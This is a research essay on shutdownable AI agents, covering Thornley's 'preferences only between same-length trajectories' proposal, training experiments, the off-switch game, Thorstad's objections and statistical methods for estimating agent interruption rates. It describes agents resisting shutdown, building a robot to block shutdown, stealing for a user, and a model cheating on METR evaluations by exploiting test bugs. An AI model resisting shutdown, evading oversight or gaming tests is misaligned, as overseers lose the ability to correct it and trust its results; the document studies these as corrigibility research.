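Thornley's theorem applies to an agent that has a preference between being stopped and carrying on. He proposes training agents that have no preference between the two. A trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent may prefer earning $3 to earning $1 if shutdown comes on Tuesday in both cases. But it has no preference between either of these and any trajectory that ends on Wednesday. In this theory, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

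An agent that chose randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that this will not happen in deployment, because a capable agent is never certain how long it will run and so chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, however different those probabilities are. For example, resisting might lead to an early shutdown with probability 0.01 and allowing it with probability 0.99, and the two would still be same-length lotteries. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could not raise it in response to later evidence, so Thornley expects competent agents to avoid zeros.

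He then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability among them. In his example, a wheel determines the flavour of a customer's free ice cream. If she has no preference between the flavours, she will not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Together with POST extended to lotteries, this assumption implies *Neutrality*, the condition that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

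To prove this, Thornley splits two same-length lotteries X and Y into parts by length:

X = p₁X₁ + … + pₙXₙ

Y = q₁Y₁ + … + qₙYₙ.

X₁ is what X offers if the shortest possible trajectory occurs, X₂ is what it offers if the next shortest occurs, and so on. Suppose that each part of X is at least as good as the matching part of Y, and that at least one is better. By POST, the agent has no preference between X₁, X₂ and the rest, because they differ in length. Moving from X to Y therefore makes at least one part worse and only shifts probability between parts among which the agent has no preference. The agent will not accept a worse part in exchange for such a shift, so it reliably chooses X. The proof requires every probability pᵢ and qᵢ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, but their sizes otherwise make no difference.

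In one of Thornley's cases, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources resisting it:

| | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column and allows shutdown, because allowing it is better by one paperclip in both.

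The argument works whenever resistance uses resources the agent could have spent on its goals, which Thornley thinks it almost always does. One exception he discusses is an agent that accidentally builds its factory on top of the off switch, so he recommends having several switches. An agent might also reason that if it resisted and was still running later, it must be powerful and could make more paperclips. If that raised its forecast for the lower right-hand cell from 2 to 10, neither option would be better in both columns, and Neutrality would not rule out resistance. Thornley expects such an agent to spend very little on resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

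### How such an agent can still plan ahead

Neutrality alone does not say how to choose when one option is better for an early shutdown and another for a later one. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. If an early shutdown occurs, the options yield $1 and $0, and otherwise they yield $1 and $3. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent adds up the utility of an option over the possible lengths, without weighting by their probabilities. It chooses X over Y if

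Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l).

Investing is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The stronger condition is called *Neutrality+*.

The proof also assumes transitivity, a weak form of Independence, a common scale for utilities at different lengths, and the standard axioms of expected utility for lotteries whose outcomes all have the same length. On the common scale, a gain at one length exactly offsets an equal loss at another when the two lengths are equally likely. In the investment example, Neutrality implies that the agent prefers investing to a slightly worse lottery in which the short and long lengths are equally likely and have utilities of 0 and 2.8. Moving 1.2 points from the long length to the short one gives utilities of 1.2 and 1.6. The common scale and the weak form of Independence make the agent indifferent to this change.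 At both lengths, the new lottery is better than taking the dollar, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar.

Adding the utilities for different trajectory lengths with equal weight would be unwise if early shutdown were very unlikely. The builder can set the common scale in training so that gains at some lengths count less than gains at others. The agent then acts as if each length had a fixed probability, even if it knows that it could change the real probabilities. By contrast, an agent that left shutdown out of its planning would never consider the short trajectories.

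This indifference can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns a further $100 whichever option it chose. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing one of about $3. But a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback. He replies that the agent won't resist, so people can shut it down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts.

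A neutral agent might also arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. Suppose it expects news about whether the later part of its work is worth much, and it can build a robot that prevents shutdown only if the news is good. Later shutdowns are then more likely to follow good news, so the robot raises the average value of the longer trajectories. In Thornley's example, that average rises from $2.50 to about $3.33 while the value of the shorter trajectories stays at $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot. If the robot costs $1, the values with it are about $2.33 and $1, both lower than without it, and the agent doesn't build it. Such schemes therefore have to be expensive enough to deter a neutral agent, and Thornley thinks people can help make them so.

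### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues tested whether training can produce this pattern of choice. An earlier study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, had trained simple agents on a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids, each no larger than five cells by five, and tested them on new ones. The agent collects coins of different values before a shutdown at a set time, and can delay the shutdown by stepping on a button.

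The reward function discourages the agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent plays a series of rounds on grids that look identical, and cannot remember its earlier choices. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. The experiments with these networks set λ to 0.9 and used 32 rounds per series. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds, collecting everything in the third earns 0.9 at the long length and about 1.11 at the short one. Because the agent cannot remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose between them at random and collect as much as it can at whichever length it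 chooses.

The researchers used 976 grids for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. No test grid was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training grid. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, and also fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
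|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 62 to 38 scores about 0.96, and a split of 78 to 22 scores about 0.76. Usefulness is the share of coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. The PPO and A2C agents scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on usefulness, respectively, than agents rewarded simply for the coins they collected. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random helped by reducing overfitting to the training grids.

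These tasks are small and have few steps, and Cullen and colleagues call the results early evidence. The scores measure random choice between lengths, so concluding that a trained agent would allow shutdown in the wider world also requires Thornley's argument about lotteries.

### When a shutdown carries information

A neutral agent does not need to know why somebody wants to stop it. By contrast, in the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shutdown is valuable because of the person's reason for it. A robot in the game is unsure how much a person would value some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

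Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −8 points to a person, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 point. If the person knows which case holds and stops only the harmful action, waiting for their decision is worth an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. More generally, if the action is worth U, waiting for a perfectly informed person is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U (the value of acting at once) or 0 (the value of switching off). The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working.

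A random cut-off, unlike an informed person, does not selectively stop harmful actions. If a timer stops the same action half the time, whatever its value, the expected value falls from 1 point to 0.5. The formula (1 − p) × V + p × W covers both cases, provided that V is the value of the action *given that no interruption occurs*. V is still 1 with the timer, but it is 10 with the informed person, because the person stops all the harmful actions. A planner that used V = 1 for both would wrongly treat the person's interruptions as random.

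If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting for her is worth 5 − 9e points, which is better than acting at once if e is below about 44 per cent. The robot's uncertainty about the action's value also matters. If it were certain that the action was worth 10 points, any chance of a wrong shutdown would only lower its expected score, so it would prefer to act without asking.

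### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad draws on the off-switch game to argue that Thornley's theorem does not show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. The theorem concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it shouldn't than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could change both what an agent believes and what it prefers.

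Thorstad argues that a request to stop gives an agent credible evidence that continuing may lead to disaster. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 points by continuing and sees a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would lose 1,000,000 points. The catastrophe lowers the expected value by only 1 point, so the agent continues. If a request to stop raises the agent's estimate of that chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 points, and the agent has reason to stop. An agent that prefers to respect people's wishes would also care whether it had interfered with the shutdown button after being asked to stop, which would violate the theorem's assumption that the agent is indifferent to manipulation.

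Both replies require an agent that cares about what people care about. Thorstad acknowledges that his opponents could assume an agent without such concern, but says that they would have to defend the assumption. An agent can fail to do everything people want and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. In Thorstad's version of the problem, the request comes before the agent can touch the button, but a real agent might block the request itself, for example if it cared only about paperclips. An agent that values people's judgement would leave them able to make the request, as in the off-switch game.

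He also objects that POST makes agents less useful. On one of his grids, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a perfectly neutral one presses it only half the time. The loss can grow without limit as the coins on the longer route become more valuable. But when there are only two possible lengths, a neutral agent that collects everything available at its chosen length loses at most half the value an ordinary agent would collect, because it chooses the better length half the time.

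Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes. This person reasons that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, so he decides not to pay, overlooking that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which somebody asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing saves $10 whether or not the windscreen is broken, but it makes a broken windscreen more likely. Thornley says the argument for refusing fails because the driver prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a broken one. A neutral agent has no matching preference between a long trajectory and a short one.

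This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly by its own standards, but the user may still prefer the long trajectory. In the theft example, the user loses about $97 on average. Cullen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, which would be closer to the number of coins collected. They chose their measure because an agent that always took the longer game to collect more coins would violate POST. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks the evidence on this is still weak.

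### The state in which a stopped agent leaves its work

An agent that lets people stop it may still leave things in a harmful state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* mentions that safe shutdown can be defined to include only states in which the agent shuts down harmlessly. The designs differ in whether they give the agent a reason to reach such a state.

Q-learning and compensation both keep an agent from interfering with its off switch by removing its concern for what happens when someone uses it. A Q-learning agent learns the value of its actions as if nobody ever overrode them, so in the record-moving example it would delete the record before writing the copy, to gain 1 point. Under compensation, the agent receives the full expected reward whenever somebody stops it, so it also has no reason to care what it leaves half done.

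A neutral agent can still have that concern, because it may prefer one trajectory to another that ends at the same early moment. In the record move, the values for interruption and completion add up to −10,000 + 100 = −9,900 if the agent deletes first and 0 + 99 = 99 if it copies first. With equal weights, it copies first, even if the real chance of a shutdown is one in a billion. But if the builder makes an early shutdown count a millionth as much as completion, the totals are about 99.99 and 99, and the agent deletes first. It still deletes first after an operator warns that she is about to stop it, because the weights do not depend on the actual probability of a shutdown.

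Builders can also handle unfinished work outside the agent's planning, with checkpoints or a fixed routine. Copilot's routine, for example, completes a file write already in progress. A fixed routine has the advantage that the agent does not decide how much more time it needs.

Thornley wants neutral agents to go on avoiding crashes, so he suggests defining shutdown as receiving a specific signal. Other ways of being disabled do not change the length of a trajectory, so the agent weighs their probabilities as usual. For example, a robot that crosses a busy road at once might have an even chance of earning 4 points or being hit and earning nothing, while waiting would earn it 3 points for certain. If the shutdown signal will come at the same time either way, the robot compares an expected 2 points with 3 and waits.

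Under this definition, however, a neutral agent may also resist being stopped by a person. If somebody kills its processes, as Summer Yue did, without sending a recognised shutdown signal, the agent counts this as a crash and may use resources to prevent it. A builder could widen the definition to include killed processes, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid the memory-intensive installation that makes the operating system kill its process.

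## How well a small failure rate can be measured

An engineer who wants a planner to ignore interruption has to show that p is below the break-even probability. For an agent that deletes a record before writing the copy, that threshold was 1/10,001. The most direct evidence is the agent's history, and the most favourable history contains no interruptions.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose every run has the same chance p of an interruption, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all finish is then (1 − p)^n. To find a 95 per cent upper limit on p, set this chance to 5 per cent:

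(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above this limit of about 3/n, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be less than 5 per cent. After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3 per cent, about thirty times the 1/10,001 needed for the record move. Lowering it to 1/10,001 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one interruption occurs in the n runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the engineer needs about 47,000 runs.

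A good system can fail such a test. If p is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the highest acceptable rate, the system still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

Showing that p is too high to ignore takes much less data. At a rate of 1/10,001, the chance of seeing any interruption in 500 runs is just under 5 per cent. So if an engineer plans 500 runs and sees even one interruption, she can reject a rate that low with the same confidence.

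*A Language for Planning with Statistics* (Martin and Allen, 2013) describes a planner that reasons this way about its own history. In one example, a robot's old program for coupling railway cars has worked 500 times in 1,000, so the planner estimates its success rate at between 47 and 53 per cent. A new program has worked once in two attempts, so its rate could be anywhere from 3 to 97 per cent. Because the two ranges overlap, the planner follows the programmer's advice to use the new program. If that program then works 70 times in 100, its range is 60 to 78 per cent, entirely above the old program's, and the planner can choose it on the evidence alone.

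A planner could compare a range for p with the break-even probability in the same way. But after a few hundred clean runs, the range would still include the break-even value of 1/10,001, so the planner would need some other basis for its choice.

### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian engineer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it on the test results. Under a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n clean runs, the average value of p is

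∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A thousand clean runs give an estimate of 1 in 1,002. The estimate reaches 1/10,001 after about 10,000 clean runs instead of 30,000, because it is an average and not an upper limit.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) apply the same formula to software development methods. If all n products of a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

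A uniform prior may look neutral, but it gives an even chance that the system fails more than half the time, which hardly anyone would believe of working software. Other priors lead to quite different estimates:

| Prior | Before testing | After 1,000 clean runs | After 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 30,002 |
| Weighted towards 0 and 1 (the beta distribution with both parameters ½) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 60,002 |
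| Expects 1 in 100,000 (beta with parameters 1 and 99,999) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 130,000 |

After 1,000 clean runs, the engineer with the last of these priors would put p well below 1/10,001, and the other two would put it well above. Her estimate was already well below 1/10,001 before the test, which hardly changed it.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). Under that assumption, an agent that has run for 30 days without failing has an even chance of lasting another 30. After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, an observer can expect a median time to failure of a million hours only if they essentially believed in that figure before the test.

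### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers first faced this problem on a large scale in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

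Butler and Finelli examine whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They use data from an earlier experiment, in which programmers cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent per input to under 0.1 per cent by removing bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

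Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving the rare ones, which take longer to find and improve the system less when fixed. In their data from a command and control system, testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

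Another idea is to have several teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that the chance of system failure is between zero and about 1 per cent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

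Testing for independence has the same difficulty. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence could underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Testing the record move is far less demanding than testing an aircraft. If a move takes a minute, 1,000 machines can make 30,000 moves in half an hour. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish even very low failure rates when a system rarely receives inputs and can be tested much faster than it runs. But the number of runs needed grows with the damage an interruption would do. If an interruption during the move were worth −10 million points instead of −10,000, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 10 million, and the engineer would need 30 million clean runs.

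For software in critical roles, Littlewood and Strigini favour designs that don't depend on such low rates. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it has performed. That limit is almost exactly the break-even probability for the record move.

### Testing when the tests may be misleading

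Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Since 2011, statisticians have also developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid choosing a prior arbitrarily. An assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, such as being 75 per cent confident that p is at most 1 in 100,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

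Suppose this assessor wants to be sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior places 75 per cent of the probability exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the remaining 25 per cent just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean, independent runs, her confidence is

0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)^n],

which reaches 95 per cent after about 20,500 runs. Her initial confidence saves her about a third of the 30,000.

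*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to an assessor who doubts the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao add a parameter λ, the chance that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. If λ is 1, every run repeats the first result, so a system with a p of 10 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of passing any number of tests. They find that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

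*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor doubts that her tests are independent, a long run without failures can make her less confident in a system. As a simplified example, suppose she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that p is 1 in 100,000, a 24 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, and a 1 per cent chance that her tests cannot detect a failure at all. After 50,000 runs without a failure, she is about 97.5 per cent confident that p is 1 in 100,000. After 500,000, her confidence has dropped to 34 per cent. Even if p were 1 in 100,000, she would expect about five failures by then, so the most likely explanation is that her tests cannot detect failures.

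A record with a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than a spotless one, because it rules out the possibility that later results just repeat the first. A clean record also causes no such decline if the software might be perfect, as a very simple reactor protection system might be. This exception is unlikely to apply to AI agents, which depend on networks, memory limits and other people's services.

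*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure in future. This is closer to what a planner needs than a confidence level for p, but the method still models each run as an independent trial.

### Why an agent's runs are not independent

Agent runs started at the same time may share a machine, a network connection or a model server. Suppose an engineer makes 30,000 runs in 30 batches of 1,000, and an outage would stop a whole batch. She then has only 30 trials for measuring the chance of an outage. If all 30 batches finish without an outage, the upper limit on that chance is about 10 per cent per batch, and the same limit applies to each run.

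Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for such a batch effect in tens of thousands of agent runs published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Zhao compared how often two runs of a task both succeeded when they started close together versus further apart. Across all models, there was no clear difference. But in simulations, the test detected a moderate correlation of 0.1 only 5 to 13 per cent of the time, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. The test also measured task success rather than crashes, which may cluster more strongly.

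Updates reduce the amount of relevant evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that running the fixed program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. If a company updates its agent every month, and the agent moves 1,000 records a month, each version completes at most 1,000 runs. The limit for each version stays at 0.3 per cent unless the engineer can justify counting runs of earlier versions.

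New tasks have a similar effect, because a failure rate applies to a program in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Anthropic's error rate on Terminal-Bench changed more than tenfold when only the resource limits changed. Moving thirty thousand records without a failure would therefore be weak evidence of how reliably an agent can install a library.

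Logs may also miss interruptions, since a crash can stop the process that would record it. If the log catches only half of all interruptions, n runs with no recorded interruptions limit p to 6/n, and the engineer needs 60,000 runs instead of 30,000. She can reduce this problem by having a separate machine record the start of every run and counting any run without a recorded end as interrupted.

A clean history is even weaker evidence about shutdowns, because their probability depends on what the agent does. If an agent has always copied records before deleting the originals, its history contains no runs in which a supervisor saw records disappear and had a reason to stop it. A test without a supervisor provides no evidence about shutdowns, however many times the engineer repeats it.

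### Rates that people have measured

Anthropic counted infrastructure errors in between 0.5 and 5.8 per cent of tasks, which is at least fifty times the break-even probability for the record move. Rates this high are easy to measure. If five runs in 1,000 end in an interruption, the 95 per cent lower limit on p is about 0.2 per cent, well above break-even, so 1,000 runs are more than enough to justify copying first.

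Hardware failures seem to be much rarer for any one machine. If one of the very large computers that Saxena and colleagues describe has 200,000 nodes and fails every four hours, each node fails about once in 800,000 hours, or roughly 90 years. An agent that runs on one node for an hour would then have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of that node failing. Even Anthropic's lowest figure is thousands of times higher, though it covers a whole task rather than an hour. An engineer who used only the hardware rate would presumably miss most interruptions.

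Researchers have also begun to apply survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, to language-model agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents through episodes of up to 20 steps and estimates the hazard rate for ending the episode, with a separate term for each step so that the rate can rise or fall. If an agent reaches step 20 without ending the episode, the analysis records that it survived 20 steps, without estimating when the episode would have ended.

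These rates measure how often the agent itself ends an episode, not how often it is interrupted, but the same method would work for interruptions. A log of crashes usually mixes short and long runs, and counting the steps each run survived uses all of them without treating a finished ten-step job as evidence about step 500.

### The constant-hazard model of agent success

A larger body of data concerns how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. METR times how long people need for each task and reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early results about as well as the curve METR had used. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If T is its 50 per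 cent horizon, it succeeds at a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/T),

and its hazard rate is ln 2/T, or about 0.69/T. T is then the agent's half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that has an even chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two.

The model predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon is about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80 per cent horizon is 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. For a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the model predicts that a task must be about 1/700 as long as the 50 per cent horizon, or about five seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody had checked the prediction at that level, and Ord left open whether the model holds for other sets of tasks.

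Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20 per cent.

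In early 2026, Fergus Hamilton and Ord each concluded that the hazard rate of AI agents falls as a task goes on. Zhao, who reports both findings, argues that the success curve cannot show this. If half of all tasks have a 50 per cent chance of failure in every hour and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, 30 per cent of attempts fail in the first hour. The surviving attempts are mostly on the easier tasks, so only about 24 per cent of them fail in the second hour. The overall hazard rate falls even though the rate for each task is constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

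Zhao's remedy is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If a task has a constant hazard rate h, an agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−ht). It succeeds in two independent runs with probability

e^(−ht) × e^(−ht) = e^(−h × 2t),

which is also its chance of completing one task of twice the length. This remains true on average over many tasks, provided that short and long tasks have the same mix of hazard rates. With constant hazards, agents should therefore solve a one-hour task twice in two attempts as often as they solve a two-hour task once. If they do so more often, the hazard rate rises during a task.

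None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data shows a falling hazard rate. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the results point to a rising rate, even when Zhao compares only runs from different batches. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and none of the ten most capable models shows a clear rise when Zhao uses only tasks that people were actually timed on. Zhao also notes that the apparent rise may mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. The work is a single-author preprint, and its statistical assumptions cannot be tested on METR's data. AI assistants did much of the derivation, which Zhao checked.

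The same confusion could arise in a crash log. If some machines are much less reliable than others, their overall crash rate will fall as runs get longer, even though no machine becomes safer with time. An engineer who applied the low rate from late in long runs to a new run on an unknown machine would underestimate the risk of a crash.

### Three answers for one model

METR's June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) show how much an estimated failure rate can depend on the definition of failure. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR usually counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon with them counted as successes and with them left out. The last two columns below come from applying Ord's constant-hazard model to each result.

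| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Failures per minute | Chance of failing a ten-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | about 0.001 | about 1% |
| Left out | 71 hours | about 0.00016 | about 0.16% |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | under 0.00005 | under 0.05% |

The implied rates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same evaluation. The statistical uncertainty is even larger. METR's 95 per cent interval is 5 to 40 hours if cheating counts as failure, and 13 to 11,400 hours if attempts that involved cheating are excluded. The second interval is so wide partly because excluding those attempts removes all the data for several long tasks. Across both intervals, the implied rate ranges from about 0.002 to 0.000001 failures per minute. METR does not regard any of the three horizons as a robust measurement.

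None of these figures is an interruption rate. An agent that hands in a wrong answer has failed the task without being interrupted. The minutes are also minutes of human work, not running time; eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a 50 per cent time horizon does not measure continuous runtime. Zhao's main analyses exclude runs that METR had flagged with fatal errors, and many of the crashes may be among those runs. The conversion to failures per minute also assumes a constant hazard, so it only illustrates how widely the estimates spread.

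An engineer counting interruptions must also decide what to include. Suppose a tool server disconnects in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the agent reconnects and carries on in 98 of them but abandons the other two. The interruption rate is 1 per cent if every disconnection counts, and 0.02 per cent if only the abandoned runs do. For the break-even test, p should include only interruptions that lead to the outcome W describes. If W describes a record lost halfway through a move, only the two abandoned runs count towards p, and the time lost in reconnecting is included in V.

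## Deciding when the failure rate is uncertain

After testing an agent, an engineer may still have several estimates of its interruption probability and not know which is right. If she can say how likely each one is to be correct, she needs only their weighted average to make a single decision. An option's expected value, (1 − p) × V + p × W, is linear in p, so averaging it over the estimates gives the same result as calculating it once at their average.

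### Doubt about the estimate

Suppose the engineer is 99 per cent confident that a record move has a one-in-a-million chance of interruption. If she is wrong, perhaps because her test machines had more memory than the real ones, the chance is one in ten. The mean is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

which is ten times the break-even probability of 1/10,001. Deleting first is then worth 89.9 points and copying first 98.9. The agent should copy first, even though the engineer is almost sure that deleting first is better. If she is right, deleting first gains about 1 point, but if she is wrong it loses about 999.

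Nearly all of the mean failure rate comes from the 1 per cent chance of the higher rate, so lowering the main estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would not change the choice. Deleting first is better only if the chance of the higher rate is below about 1 in 1,010, so even 99.9 per cent confidence in the main estimate is not quite enough.

This reasoning comes from *Probing the Improbable*, in which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg write the probability of a harmful event X as

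P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here A means that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A). An argument can be unsound in its theory, its model or its calculations. For an agent, the theory might be that runs fail independently, the model might be a list of the machine's components and their failure rates, and the calculation might be a script that counts crashes in a log. Ord and colleagues use the frequency of errors in hospital drug doses to suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. In the record move, that chance alone would be as much doubt as the engineer can accept.

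One example is the safety analysis of an American particle collider, which took about 30 steps to reach an estimated risk of less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, but nobody could have known that beforehand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider mostly reflects the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

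Ord and colleagues argue that a very low estimate can't fall much further, in reply to the objection that doubt could equally well lower the estimate. The engineer's estimate for the record move is one in a million, so it can be too high by at most one in a million, but it is too low by a factor of 100,000 if the true rate is one in ten.

Some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. Suppose another engineer, also 99 per cent reliable, uses different data and reaches the same estimate. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 10,000 times. The mean then falls to about 1 in 90,000, and deleting first is better again. Independence is hard to achieve, however, as Knight and Leveson found when separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

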